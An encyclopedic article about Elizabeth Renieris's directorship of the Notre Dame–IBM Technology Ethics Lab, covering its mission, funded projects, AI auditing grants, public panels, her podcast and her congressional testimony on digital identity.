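# Elizabeth Renieris and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab

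## What the lab was set up to do and why Renieris was chosen to lead it

The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab is a research unit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. It funds and produces practical work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. The university and IBM launched it on June 30, 2020, and IBM committed $20 million to it over ten years. Elizabeth Renieris, a lawyer who works on data governance and human rights, became its founding director in January 2021. She left in 2022, most likely between late May and September.

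The lab launched a few months into the coronavirus pandemic. Gibbons (2020), in *Notre Dame, IBM launch Tech Ethics Lab to tackle the ethical implications*, listed its subjects as AI, machine learning and quantum computing. Writing for the university's news service, Gibbons expected the work to matter especially for technology's role in getting through the pandemic and for the systemic inequality at the center of that summer's debate on racial justice. The Wall Street Journal gave more specific examples, including bias in facial recognition and who should have access to quantum computers powerful enough to break encryption, as Inside Quantum Technology reported in *IBM, Notre Dame Launch Lab to Focus on Tech Ethics*. The plan then was for two co-directors, not yet chosen, and dozens of researchers, faculty members and students.

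In a later account of its history, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab says that new technologies risked losing society's trust and that industry had to prove it could handle them responsibly. This motive for the lab is plainly IBM's. In a launch statement that Social TV reprinted, Notre Dame law professor Mark McKenna criticized the "ready, fire, aim" way of building technology and hoped for standards that would make developers consider ethical effects throughout the process.

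### A center for scholarship and a lab for tools

Notre Dame already had a center for academic work on these questions, the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND-TEC), with McKenna as its founding director. It opened in 2019 and came to connect some 30 faculty members from more than a dozen academic units, according to Garry in *ND-TEC and Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announce new leadership*. The lab is a separate unit inside the center. Kirsten Martin, a professor of technology ethics who succeeded McKenna as the center's director in July 2021, called the lab "our applied research arm", as Fox reported in *Kirsten Martin named director of Notre Dame's Technology Ethics Center* (2021).

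Renieris explained how the lab's work would differ from ND-TEC's in a 2021 podcast interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Starting Now On Technology Ethics*. She described ND-TEC as a very traditional research center, with many tenured professors who write peer-reviewed journal articles. The lab, she said, would make things that practitioners could use. Her examples were open-source toolkits, model legislation (draft laws that a legislature can adapt), explainer videos and model audits (structured checks of automated systems for faults such as bias). She wanted these to reach companies, lawmakers, policy makers and civil society. She also said the lab was trying to develop a curriculum that would turn core scholarship into something executives and technologists could apply.

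The lab had a practical reason to stay inside the university, since its projects could draw on theory the faculty was already producing. Renieris thought the field lacked institutions that "can translate between academia and practice." She did not expect the lab's own staff to do most of this work, and she planned a public call for proposals from teams that mixed industries and sectors. These teams would draw on Notre Dame scholarship to address problems such as the return to offices and schools during the pandemic. The lab she described in 2021 was mainly a funder and convener, rather less like the large research group in the launch reports.

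### Renieris's route to the job

Renieris also described her own career as translation between groups. After law school she worked for a couple of years in the general counsel's office of the US Department of Homeland Security, which was created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. More than a decade after the attacks, she noticed how much of the emergency infrastructure was still in place. In 2012 she moved to London for a master of laws degree. She started working there, "accidentally" as she put it, on the first draft of what became the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The work brought her into contact with the online advertising and financial technology industries.

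Back in the United States, she divided her time between privacy law and blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin. She disliked some of the conduct she saw in this work, and saw more of it when she worked in-house at start-ups in Silicon Valley and elsewhere. She concluded that part of the problem was that the right people were not included in discussions, and that technologists were talking past lawyers and policy makers. In late 2017 she founded a consultancy, Hackylawyer, to bring those groups together.

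The University of Notre Dame announced her appointment on January 26, 2021. By then she had advised the World Bank, the UK Parliament and the European Commission. She also held a technology and human rights fellowship at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and a practitioner fellowship at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab. Her Stanford project dealt with digital identity and what it means for civil society, according to Stanford University's *Elizabeth M. Renieris*. Notre Dame gave her a faculty post as professor of the practice.

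The lab needed someone who knew how regulations are drafted and how start-ups treat their lawyers, and who could talk to both regulators and start-ups. ND-TEC already had scholars, so it was probably an advantage that Renieris did not have the résumé of an academic ethicist.

The three people who commented on the appointment agreed that the lab should affect practice, but they stressed different things:

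- McKenna spoke about reach. He called the lab the university's main vehicle for engaging industry, policy makers and other leading voices in the field, and for having "real, practical effect."
- Renieris spoke about direction. She wanted to steer the design and development of technology toward more equity and justice, through research that would produce best practices and in the end shape both industry and public policy.
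- Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, spoke about trust. For her the lab was a research initiative that fitted IBM's commitment to industry standards for responsible technology, under which innovations would put people first and broadly benefit society.

These aims are compatible but different. A standard can raise public trust in a product without reducing inequality, and only Renieris named equity and justice as the goal.

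### Mission, values and audiences

Her phrase appeared in the lab's mission statement. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab set out to promote human values in technology and ultimately to help steer its design, development, deployment and use "in the direction of more equity and justice." It planned to do this mainly through applied, interdisciplinary research projects. It also planned to form alliances with industry, host debate, help develop ethical standards and inform laws and policies.

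Four groups of values accompany the mission:

- **Equity and justice.** Technology often leaves marginalized people behind or exposes them to the worst abuses of their rights, so the lab supports projects that address those disparities.
- **Honesty and integrity.** The lab expects to be wrong at times and undertakes to acknowledge its mistakes.
- **Diversity, inclusivity and interdisciplinarity.** It seeks contributors from many communities, disciplines and sectors.
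- **Impact, action and practice.** It wants to turn theory and policy recommendations into things people do.

The surviving copies of this statement date from after Renieris's directorship, but most of the mission is demonstrably older. Renieris stated the equity and justice aim in almost the same words when she was appointed. ThinkND's *Elizabeth M. Renieris (Co-Moderator)*, a biography for a 2021 speaker series, describes her as overseeing projects "to promote human values in technology." On November 15, 2021, Vota's *Apply Now* (2021) advertised the lab's first call for proposals in language that closely matches the mission, including the phrase "tangible, applied, and interdisciplinary research projects." The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2021 at the Lab*, a review from that December, opens with nearly the same sentence as the later mission page.

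The values are harder to date because none of those 2021 texts includes the list. Some of them sound like Renieris. In the interview, she argued that nobody can separate technology ethics from a conversation about values, and she praised institutions that act on imperfect knowledge and then admit they must change course, which is close to the pledge on mistakes. But someone else could have written the list after she left.

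The wording has since changed. The lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* describes the aim as making the way people design, build and use technology "ethical and human-centered", without the earlier reference to equity and justice.

The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab set out three primary audiences: companies and other organizations that build or use new technologies, lawmakers and policy makers, and academics and researchers. A second group consists of students, civil society organizations that hold companies and governments to account, and investors, who can reward or discourage ethical design. This undated written list differs a little from the one Renieris gave in 2021, when she put civil society alongside companies and policy makers and treated academics mainly as the source of the lab's theory.

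### What "applied, relational ethics" meant

Renieris said at her appointment that the lab would focus on "applied, relational ethics." "Applied" covers the toolkits and model laws. Relational ethics means judging an action or a system by the relationships and dependencies it creates, as well as by its effects on separate individuals.

Renieris brought up relational ethics in the MIT Sloan Management Review interview after one of the hosts suggested that AI could help people see their own biases. She was wary, and replied that a company can report a better outcome, but better relative to what, and with what trade-offs? New technologies are also used together, and AI combined with networks and other advanced systems is more than the sum of its parts, which makes it harder to undo when something goes wrong. Yet people tend to examine one implementation and "tweak around the edges" without asking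 how it fits into a larger system, what feedback loops it creates, or how it affects the system as a whole. Relational ethics was useful to her because it starts from those questions.

Her remarks on vaccine passports and immunity certificates show the difference this makes. A narrow review of such a certificate might check that it is accurate and keeps health data secure. Renieris wanted people to ask what they would think of the scheme in five or ten years. Her experience at Homeland Security had taught her that emergency measures often become permanent, and that a trade-off that looks right in the moment can look wrong later. An accurate and secure certificate could still fail on those grounds, for instance if employers or landlords kept demanding it after the emergency ended.

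One difficulty with this approach is that systems have no natural boundary. Renieris did not say in the interview how far out an assessor should look, or how to weigh harm to the wider system against benefit to the product's users. The approach is more useful for deciding what to examine than for passing or failing a product. It also does not quite fit some of what the lab planned to produce. A toolkit usually helps one organization examine one system, which is the kind of close-up view she was warning about. Model legislation suits the approach better because it can set rules for a whole sector.

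### The dates of her directorship

The lab's own announcements supply most of the fixed points:

- **January 26, 2021:** Notre Dame announces the appointment.
- **April 2021:** The lab holds its first event, a panel on putting ethical principles into action.
- **July 16, 2021:** Renieris testifies on digital identity before a task force of the US House Financial Services Committee.
- **Fall 2021:** The lab opens its first call for proposals.
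- **October 28, 2021:** The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab reports that she has also become a senior research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She remains director.
- **January 28, 2022:** The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announces its first awards. Renieris comments as founding director, next to IBM's Betsy Greytok as co-director.
- **March 21, 2022:** The lab's podcast, in Audible's listing, releases an episode with Renieris as host.

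Her departure has to be inferred from changes in her job titles. The author note to *Should Organizations Link Responsible AI and Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Kiron, Renieris and Mills, 2022), dated May 24, 2022, in MIT Sloan Management Review, still lists her as the lab's founding director. On September 20, BCG (2022), the consulting firm that had co-produced a new report with her, introduced her only as an Oxford researcher and a guest editor of the review. Her biography in that report, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022), lists her consultancy and three former fellowships but not the lab.

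She therefore most likely left between May 24 and September 20, 2022, though she may have left slightly earlier, since author notes can be out of date when they appear. By December 15, the lab's associate director, Erin Klawitter, was speaking for it in its *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab Announces Award Winners From Second Annual CFP* (2022). Klawitter later became managing director, and Nuno Moniz, a computer scientist, took that post in November 2023. Neither the December 2022 announcement nor the one about Moniz mentions Renieris, and her later biographies give no date or reason for her leaving.

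## How the lab selected and funded projects

The lab's first call for proposals was the only funding round that fell entirely within Renieris's directorship. It opened in the fall of 2021, and in January 2022 the lab awarded 26 outside teams an average of about $19,000 each. The teams promised a finished product within the year. A second round, on auditing AI, opened in August 2022, around the time she left, and gave larger grants to fewer teams.

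### The first call

The lab offered $500,000 in total, and each proposal had to address at least one of six themes. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab listed several topics under each theme, including these:

- Scale: what risks do very large data models create?
- Automation: how can people keep their autonomy when machines make more of the decisions?
- Identification: what would an ethical digital identity scheme look like?
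- Prediction: what recourse should someone have against a prediction about them?
- Persuasion: where does persuasion become manipulation?
- Adoption: what ethical rules should an organization follow when it buys technology?

Renieris probably had a large part in choosing these themes, although the lab did not say who wrote them. Her Stanford fellowship was on digital identity, and the identification theme also covered immunity certificates, which she had discussed in her 2021 interview.

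Each team had to promise a defined deliverable and complete it by December 2022. The text that Vota republished listed draft legislation, code, white papers, product design principles and visualizations as examples. It did not restrict who could apply, and the winners were university professors, start-ups, charities, a law firm employee and several independent researchers. Vota's notice appeared eight days before the November 23 deadline, and the lab announced its choices on January 28.

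The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab received more than 100 proposals, including 46 from North America, 28 from Africa and 19 from Europe. It recommended 26 of them for funding totaling just over $500,000. Its announcement did not give the size of individual grants, the judges' names or their criteria. In December 2022 the lab said it had funded 27 proposals, but the January list has 26 entries, and IBM also gave 26 in its corporate responsibility report for 2021.

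### What the 26 teams promised

Many teams promised more than one thing. Sorted by main product, the projects divide roughly like this:

| Main product | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| White papers, reports and policy briefs | 9 | Harms from forecasting systems; digital ID in four Central African countries |
| Guidelines, frameworks, handbooks and toolkits | 8 | An audit framework for games that nudge children; ethical AI criteria for venture capital investors |
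| Software, datasets and other working tools | 5 | A test dataset for gender bias; a web tool for interpreting social media posts |
| Model legislation | 2 | A duty of data loyalty; "information fiduciary" rules for AI |
| Public media | 2 | A website imagining Supreme Court decisions by language models; virtual reality scenes about eye-tracking |

All four kinds of product that Renieris had named in 2021 appear in the list, but only one project promised a toolkit, two a model law, one a video and one an audit framework. White papers and similar documents were the most common. Practitioners can use these more easily than journal articles, but they still have to read them and work out what to do. The size of the grants may explain the mix, since $19,000 will pay for a good report but not for much software engineering.

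About nine projects were based at North American institutions, five at European, four at African, two at Asian and one at a Latin American institution. Four more each involved institutions on two continents, and one award went to a single independent researcher. If a shared project counts for each continent involved, North America won 12 awards from 46 proposals, Africa 5 from 28 and Europe 8 from 19. European applicants had the highest success rate and African applicants the lowest, but the numbers are small and the lab did not explain how it counted proposals from teams that spanned continents.

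The list is less centered on the United States by subject. At least six projects dealt with Africa, Latin America or international development, including one on bias in Spanish-language models and one on monitoring how climate change affects Kenyan crops. Another four dealt with nudging or deceptive design. None of the descriptions mentions procurement or immunity certificates, although the lab had asked about both.

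No awardee listed an affiliation with Notre Dame or IBM. This kept the money from going to either founder's own researchers, but it also departed from Renieris's plan for teams that would draw on Notre Dame scholarship. The project descriptions do not mention drawing on that scholarship.

In this round, the lab prioritized breadth, funding projects on many subjects in many countries. It paid less attention to whether the results would be used. Teams had to deliver a product that other people could use, but the published terms did not require them to test it with users or find an organization to adopt it. Only one project, from the auditing company BABL AI, set out to study whether measures of this kind work.

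### From promise to product

The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab said it would make the finished work available on its website, and on December 15, 2022, when the projects' year was nearly over, it said it would add links "in the coming months." The clearest evidence that the work was delivered comes from the teams.

The company BABL AI promised a dashboard and a best-practices report on how well efforts to reduce AI's ethical risks worked. The report, *The Current State of AI Governance* (Brown, 2023), appeared in March 2023. It credited the lab with part of the funding and described a yearlong study based on surveys, interviews and a literature review. The researchers asked which governance tools organizations were using, whether the tools worked and, if so, why.

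They found that "significantly less than half" of organizations that use or develop AI had any formal or substantial governance structure for it. Nearly all the organizations with one had finished drafting a framework and were, on average, just starting to put it into practice, but had not yet developed metrics of its effectiveness. The team also found that organizations needed inventories of their AI systems, struggled to hire people with the right skills and seldom involved outside stakeholders.

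The lack of metrics also limited the study, because researchers can't learn much about what works by surveying companies that don't measure the effect of their governance. The study mainly described current practice, and Brown presented it as the first step in a longer project to measure effectiveness.

Brown's announcement omits the sample size and how the team found its respondents, so the "less than half" figure is a weak guide to organizations in general. The finding could still be right, but BABL AI sells audits and training, so it had a commercial interest in reporting that most organizations lack governance. The company used the same podcast episode to discuss the report and promote a new certificate program for auditors, according to BABL AI's *AI Governance Report & Auditor Training*.

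The report shows little sign of academic use. Its entry in the philosophy archive PhilArchive (Davidovic 2022, *Current State of AI Governance*) shows 45 downloads and no citations. Most readers probably got the report from BABL AI's site, so the download count is a poor measure of its use by companies. Brown's announcement does not mention the promised dashboard.

Legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog, G.S. Hans and Neil Richards promised to produce model federal and state legislation that would place a duty of loyalty on companies holding people's data. Lawyers and trustees owe a similar duty, which forbids them from enriching themselves at the expense of the people they serve.

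In *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (2023), Richards, Hartzog and Francis published a model state statute and said there would be a federal version too. Hans was not an author, but Jordan Francis, a legal research fellow, was. This is almost certainly the work the lab funded, given its subject, its two lead authors and the plan for both state and federal versions. The full text is dated December 12, 2023, about a year after the lab's deadline.

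The statute has two layers. The first is a general rule: a company may not handle data or design technology in a way that conflicts with the best interests of the people who trust it. A conflict exists when the company takes a disproportionate share of the benefit compared with the risk those people bear. The second layer adds stricter duties in five areas where betrayal is most likely:

- collecting data
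- personalizing services
- passing data to others
- influencing people through design
- managing contact between users

Under the collection duty, for instance, a company could generally take only the data it reasonably needs to provide the service someone has requested.

Consent would not excuse a breach of the general duty. Richards and colleagues compare this to food safety law, under which a shopper can't agree to buy unsafe food. People could sue, and a court could make a company give up its gains, even if the victim could not show an easily measured loss.

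Critics often call data loyalty too vague. In response, the essay limits the duty to a person's "exposure," meaning how vulnerable that person has become in the particular relationship. Google would not have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, although a dental health app might. Neither could sell users' data to insurers who might use it against them. The central test is still somewhat vague. The essay quotes the clause on conflicts twice, once with "disproportionate" and once with "significantly disproportionate," which a court could easily treat as different thresholds.

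Of the four products followed here, this one comes closest to Renieris's idea of relational ethics, because it regulates the relationship between a person and a company. That approach also limits its reach, since the loyalty duties protect only people who have entrusted something to the company directly. Richards and colleagues accept that lawmakers would need further rules for data brokers and advertising networks, which have no direct relationship with the people whose data they use.

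The drafters wanted a bill that could pass, so they based it on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that got through committee in 2022 but never became law. They copied some provisions word for word and said openly that the result was not their ideal statute.

The idea reached the US Senate in October 2023, when Hartzog, Richards and Durrie (2023) answered a written question from Senator Josh Hawley about how to stop developers of large language models from exploiting users' data. They recommended a two-layer duty of loyalty and attached an earlier essay of theirs on the subject. For the wording, however, they started from a different text, a clause in the pending Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, because it could build on that bill's existing support. Their letter is good evidence that the scholars had lawmakers' attention, but not that anyone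 used the model statute.

Two of the awards the lab announced in 2022 were for practitioner handbooks. Shyam Krishnakumar and Titiksha Vashist of the Pranava Institute promised an ethical design manual to help designers recognize and avoid choices that lead to dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people against their own interests. Three people at Simprints, a nonprofit that provides biometric identification for aid and health programs, promised a handbook, presentations and a webinar on using biometrics responsibly in international development. The lab's two award announcements from that year don't show whether the teams finished or who used their work.

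Simprints suited such a handbook because it knew the practical problems. As a biometrics provider, it also had a stake in the answer and was unlikely to conclude that aid agencies should do without biometrics. The lab also funded a project with a different starting point. Shankar Narayan, Nandini Ranganathan and Hanson Hosein planned to bring people who might be subject to biometric surveillance together with regulators and technology producers, and to let the community set the agenda. *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab announces project funding including biometrics*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, covers this project.

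Some first-round projects led to further work with the lab. Ravit Dotan of the University of Pittsburgh, who had received a grant for the venture capital framework, won a second grant to develop a way to audit how mature an organization's responsible AI practices are. The second proposal explicitly built on the first project. Marianna Ganapini, a philosopher who worked on the audit framework for children's games and social media, became a visiting fellow of the lab in September 2023.

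### The second call: auditing AI

The second call had one theme, AI auditing, instead of six. Governments were already proposing and passing AI laws, but there was no broad agreement on how to check a system before and during use. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Call for Proposals* used financial auditing as a model. A financial auditor inspects evidence for misstatements or fraud, and an AI auditor might examine design documents, code and training data for bias or inaccuracy. The comparison is limited because the AI auditing field still had to agree on what to measure, train auditors and decide who could certify them.

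The terms were more generous and more demanding. Teams could request up to $60,000 and would have all of 2023 to do the work, but they had to submit a detailed budget and timeline. Research papers, which had not been among the example deliverables in the first call, were now the first suggestion. The lab was perhaps becoming more comfortable with conventional academic output.

The lab selected 19 projects from nine countries and awarded more than $930,000. One winner, the drug company Takeda, declined the money, so the other 18 teams received an average of about $52,000 each, more than two and a half times the first-round average. BABL AI, PolicyLab Africa, the auditing charity ForHumanity and Dotan were among the winners again.

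The abstracts in the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *2022–2023 CFP* describe several kinds of training, including a 30-hour course for auditors working under the European Union's AI Act and a simulated hiring tool for trainees to audit. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan planned a short book on algorithm auditing, to be written by working auditors and their legal advisers in an intensive "book sprint." Teams in Singapore and Brazil looked at how to give people affected by AI a voice in audits.

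More of these projects included a practical test. BABL AI planned to write criteria for the yearly bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools, then use them to audit real organizations. A team at the University of Queensland planned to test its framework on AI in child and family services, domestic violence services and welfare payments. The framework would assess whether an AI system's decisions might traumatize people who use those services. A larger budget and a single theme made such tests easier, and the tests addressed a weakness of the first round.

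It is unclear whether Renieris was still director when the lab designed this call. She most likely left between late May and September 2022. Applications opened on August 15, and planning must have started earlier. Program manager Nicole McAlee signed the call, which does not mention Renieris. The theme fits Renieris's earlier plans for model audits, but no source credits her with the call.

The grants were the research part of a wider program. According to the lab's *Auditing AI Initiative*, it also planned an undergraduate course on conducting an ethics audit, with teaching cases, video tutorials and toolkits for public use. The course was due to start in the fall of 2023.

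The first group of grantees had met only in virtual sessions. In June 2023 the lab brought the second group to Notre Dame to present unfinished work and discuss it over meals (Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, 2023). Ganapini gave the opening talk, and Heather Domin, IBM's associate director of the lab, spoke about auditing in practice.

Notre Dame faculty were more involved in later rounds. For the third call, on large-scale models, the lab paired each of 17 outside teams with a Notre Dame professor. The lab's *Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab Awards More Than $900,000* described this pairing as new. By 2026 the program was much smaller. That year's call drew 10 proposals from eight institutions, the lab reported, and three of the five winning projects had principal investigators at Notre Dame. Each winner could receive up to $20,000 for four months of research design, about as much as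 the average team in 2022 had received for a whole project.

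## Panels, talks, a podcast and testimony to Congress

Before awarding its first grants in January 2022, the lab held 15 public discussions, 14 of them jointly with ND-TEC, as part of its mission to bring different sectors together. Renieris also testified to Congress, and in 2022 she hosted a podcast on what religious and philosophical traditions can contribute to technology ethics.

### The Ethics in Action panel

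On April 29, 2021, Renieris moderated "Ethics in Action," an online panel that the lab counted as its first event. The panel started from a United Nations count of more than 160 sets of principles for AI ethics and governance. The lab said in its announcement that "we have limited evidence of their impact in practice," and it asked five speakers how to act on the principles.

Two of the speakers were concerned about who had written the principles, as McAlee recounted in *Ethics in Action Panel*. Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic had helped lead a comparison of many of these documents. Her team found that they shared common themes, but that most came from organizations in North America and Europe, with a smaller share from East Asia. Large regions that AI will probably affect heavily had little representation. John Havens ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineering standards body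 IEEE. Reviewers mostly liked the first draft of IEEE's guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, but found its context very Western, so the committee added material on other traditions, including Shinto and the African philosophy of Ubuntu. Havens also described IEEE's work on technical standards for measuring well-being.

Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader on AI ethics, focused on what organizations should do next. She thought they needed a vision of how AI should benefit people and societies, then principles that fit it, then governance, toolkits, teaching materials and a change of culture among designers, developers and executives. Renieris wanted the lab to produce much of what Rossi listed.

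Philippe-André Rodriguez, a Canadian foreign ministry official, said that in 2017 there was much resistance within the G7, a group of rich democracies, to treating AI as an ethical issue instead of an industrial one. Canada and France responded with a joint statement, which became the basis for the Global Partnership on AI. He said it was still hard to keep up with the technology while including countries that were only starting to discuss AI ethics.

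Fabro Steibel, who directed the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, questioned whether the priorities of richer countries fit the global south. In his view, the global north concentrates on principles and their implementation, while the south is more concerned with inclusion and education. He connected this to a fall in funding for civil society and academic work on AI ethics over the previous four years. He also said the balance between use and abuse of a technology looks different in Brazil, where by his figures 30% of people had no internet access and 40% had no bank account. Facial recognition might give some of them access to services they could not otherwise use.

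This objection is deeper than Fjeld's or Havens's, which could be addressed fairly directly by involving more people in the drafting. If Steibel is right, the panel's subject, the move from principles to practice, is itself mainly a northern concern. McAlee does not report a reply from the other speakers. Steibel's example is suggestive but incomplete, since people without bank accounts need some way to prove who they are, and facial recognition is only one option.

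### TEC Talks

The lab also ran an online series, TEC Talks, with ND-TEC. It began in February 2021, two months before the panel, with seven spring sessions on misinformation and disinformation. Seven more sessions that fall covered technology and power.

The organizers of the spring events wanted to examine how technology spreads false claims and which technical, legal and institutional responses might help, according to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Live Event Series*. On March 3, Renieris and McKenna moderated a session with two critics of large technology companies. Roger McNamee, an investor, had mentored Mark Zuckerberg but later turned against Facebook and wrote the book *Zucked*. Ifeoma Ozoma had worked on public policy at Google, Facebook and Pinterest before founding a tech accountability consultancy.

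McNamee opened by arguing that engineers optimize for efficiency, while democracy depends on Enlightenment values such as self-determination, according to ThinkND's *TEC Talks*. The contrast is a little too neat, because engineers can also optimize for safety if their company asks them to, and much depends on what the company decides to measure. The speakers also discussed how to make platforms safer. Outside the session, according to her biography in the University of Notre Dame's *What Do We Value?*, Ozoma was leading legislation with a California state senator to let workers speak about discrimination even after they had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

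McNamee and Ozoma largely agreed. There was more disagreement in the April session on anonymity, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that anonymity is key to free expression online. David Magerman, a venture capitalist, wanted people to use their real names in public debate. Both agreed that platforms should be more transparent and accountable to users.

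For the fall series, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab (2021) promised to pair leading scholars with practitioners and ask whom technology benefits and whom it harms. The guests listed in the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Live Event Series* only partly match that plan. Five of the seven sessions had only academics. The clearest pairing was in the last session, between the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz and Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a campaign group against surveillance. In another session, a Kenyan NGO director and a Nairobi-based writer discussed digital identity. Across both series, the only guest who then worked for a technology platform was Clint Smith, the chief legal officer of Discord. The organizers regularly hosted critics of the industry, but much less often had them speak with people who worked in it.

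The first fall guest, Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario, took a position on facial recognition that is hard to reconcile with Steibel's. According to ThinkND's *TEC Talks* page on the session, Stark had compared the technology to plutonium and called for a ban. He argued that software built to classify faces will always produce racial hierarchies, whatever its developers intend. Steibel was weighing the technology against exclusion from basic services, while Stark was judging its effect on the people it classifies. A Brazilian regulator would have to consider both, but the two men spoke at separate events. Stark and Kirsten Martin also discussed how reliance on corporate money narrows computer science research, a subject that bore on the event itself because IBM paid for the lab that co-hosted it.

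ND-TEC later turned TEC Talks into a podcast with Martin as host, according to ThinkND's *TEC Talks Podcast*.

### Tech on Earth

Renieris had her own podcast, *Tech on Earth*. She told one guest that it grew out of a wish to explore how religious and secular traditions from around the world could or should inform technology ethics. The podcast therefore partly answered the complaint about Western dominance that Fjeld and Havens had raised. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts* cover four episodes, and in each Renieris asks the guest to explain a tradition and then presses for practical uses.

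Renieris discussed self-driving cars, vaccine allocation and autonomous weapons with Tenzin Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk who runs an ethics center at MIT. Priyadarshi described a car that has to swerve into one of two motorcyclists to save five other people. He said most Americans would hit the rider with a helmet, who is more likely to survive, while people in many Asian settings would spare that rider because he had followed the rules. Renieris doubted that anyone could reduce such a judgment to code. Priyadarshi recommended raising ethical questions while companies are still designing a product, because they can't always undo the effects of releasing it.

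Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and theologian, was more hopeful about code. He had taken part in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary principles whose signatories in February 2020 included the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, IBM and Microsoft. Benanti uses the word "algorethics" for ethical values in a form that a machine can execute. Renieris asked for examples, and two of his were quite specific:

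- **A loan refusal.** The bank's system should tell the applicant what would have changed the answer. If the answer is a larger bank balance, the applicant can check whether the bank has the right figure. If it is a different zip code, the applicant has found a bias.
- **An insulin pump.** The device should estimate how confident it is in each decision and contact a doctor when its confidence falls below a set level.

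The pump partly addresses the doubt Renieris had raised with Priyadarshi, since the software only has to recognize a hard case and pass it to a person, though someone still has to choose the threshold. Although IBM was a signatory, Renieris did not ask Benanti how anyone would hold the signatories to voluntary principles.

Her objection to individualism came up in a discussion with Amana Raquib, a scholar of Islamic ethics in Karachi. Raquib argued that technology has become an end in itself, with efficiency and convenience as the highest values. As an alternative, she turned to the *maqasid*, the basic objectives that early Muslim theologians derived from scripture: the protection of religion, life, intellect, wealth, and honor or lineage. Scholars also rank particular interests as necessities, needs or enhancements. A care robot might save money, but Raquib would probably class the saving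 as an enhancement, which should give way to human compassion for the sick.

Renieris replied that discussions of technology ethics are often very individualistic, with much more talk of individual well-being and values than of the collective, the social and the interpersonal. She suggested that a complete view needs both. Raquib agreed, and added that in Islamic ethics the collective good takes priority when the two conflict. That rule is much stronger than what Renieris had suggested. She did not pursue the point, though it would give a human rights lawyer some reason to hesitate, since rights are supposed to protect a person even when the majority would gain by overriding them.

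She then asked for one or two practical lessons for global companies. Raquib did not think she could usefully advise on one product in isolation, because each technology is connected to others. She cited the philosopher Hans Jonas's example of steam engines, which helped miners extract coal and then created demand for more of it. She said designers should first ask whether a product needs to exist. Her view is very close to Renieris's own relational ethics.

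The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, spoke about virtue ethics, which holds that people become good through repeated practice. New technologies change daily habits, so they can also change character. Renieris asked her to explain "moral debt," Vallor's term for ethical problems that a society neglects while the eventual harm grows. Vallor's example was MiDAS, an automated system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. By her account, more than three-quarters of the people it flagged were innocent, and the state was still dealing with the legal consequences years later.

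Virtue ethics starts from individual character, but Vallor assigned virtues to everyone involved, so her version seems to avoid Renieris's complaint. In her account, designers need humility about how their products could fail, buyers have to answer for the effects of what they deploy, and regulators must protect the public. She also wanted audits after release, because good design can't anticipate everything. Renieris ended the conversation by extending the idea of habits from individuals to organizations and society, with maintenance and repair as continuing duties.

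### Testimony on digital identity

On July 16, 2021, Renieris was one of five witnesses at an online hearing of the House Financial Services Committee's AI task force. In *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on Financial Services*, Renieris (2021) stated in capital letters that the views were her own and did not necessarily reflect those of any organization she was affiliated with, and she repeated this at the hearing. The lab still publicized her appearance in a blog post, *House Financial Services Committee Testimony* (McAlee, 2021), and listed it among its highlights of the year. Her recommendations are therefore evidence of what the lab's director thought, not of the lab's policy.

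She asked Congress to:

- recognize that digital identity is becoming critical infrastructure
- have the federal government lead on standards for it
- make those standards address AI, blockchain and other new technologies
- set limits on when and why anyone can require identification
- guarantee a public option without the commercial incentives of private schemes
- prevent digital identity from becoming a tool for surveillance and control

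She worried most that digital identification would be overused. In the physical world, people rarely have to show a government ID, except on occasions such as boarding an international flight. Digital identification is quick and cheap, so businesses may start asking for it where they never did before. Many vendors also charge for each verification, which gives them a reason to want more checks. By contrast, when someone shows a paper license to buy alcohol, the agency that issued it usually doesn't know and isn't paid.

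Renieris also thought engineers defined privacy too narrowly. They often treat it as a mathematical problem, such as proving that someone is over 21 without revealing a birth date. She accepted that such techniques can help, but warned that they make a system look less intrusive, which makes organizations more comfortable asking for ID. Data can be secure while the person it describes is still open to control or manipulation. She called identity systems that use a blockchain "anything but private by design," because the ledger copies records across a network and keeps them indefinitely.

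A public option would remove the profit motive, but a good public ID would also be easy to use, and ease of use was one of the things she feared. Protection would therefore depend mostly on limits on when anyone may demand identification, and she gave little detail about those limits. Her closest model was existing laws that restrict when shops can scan a driver's license.

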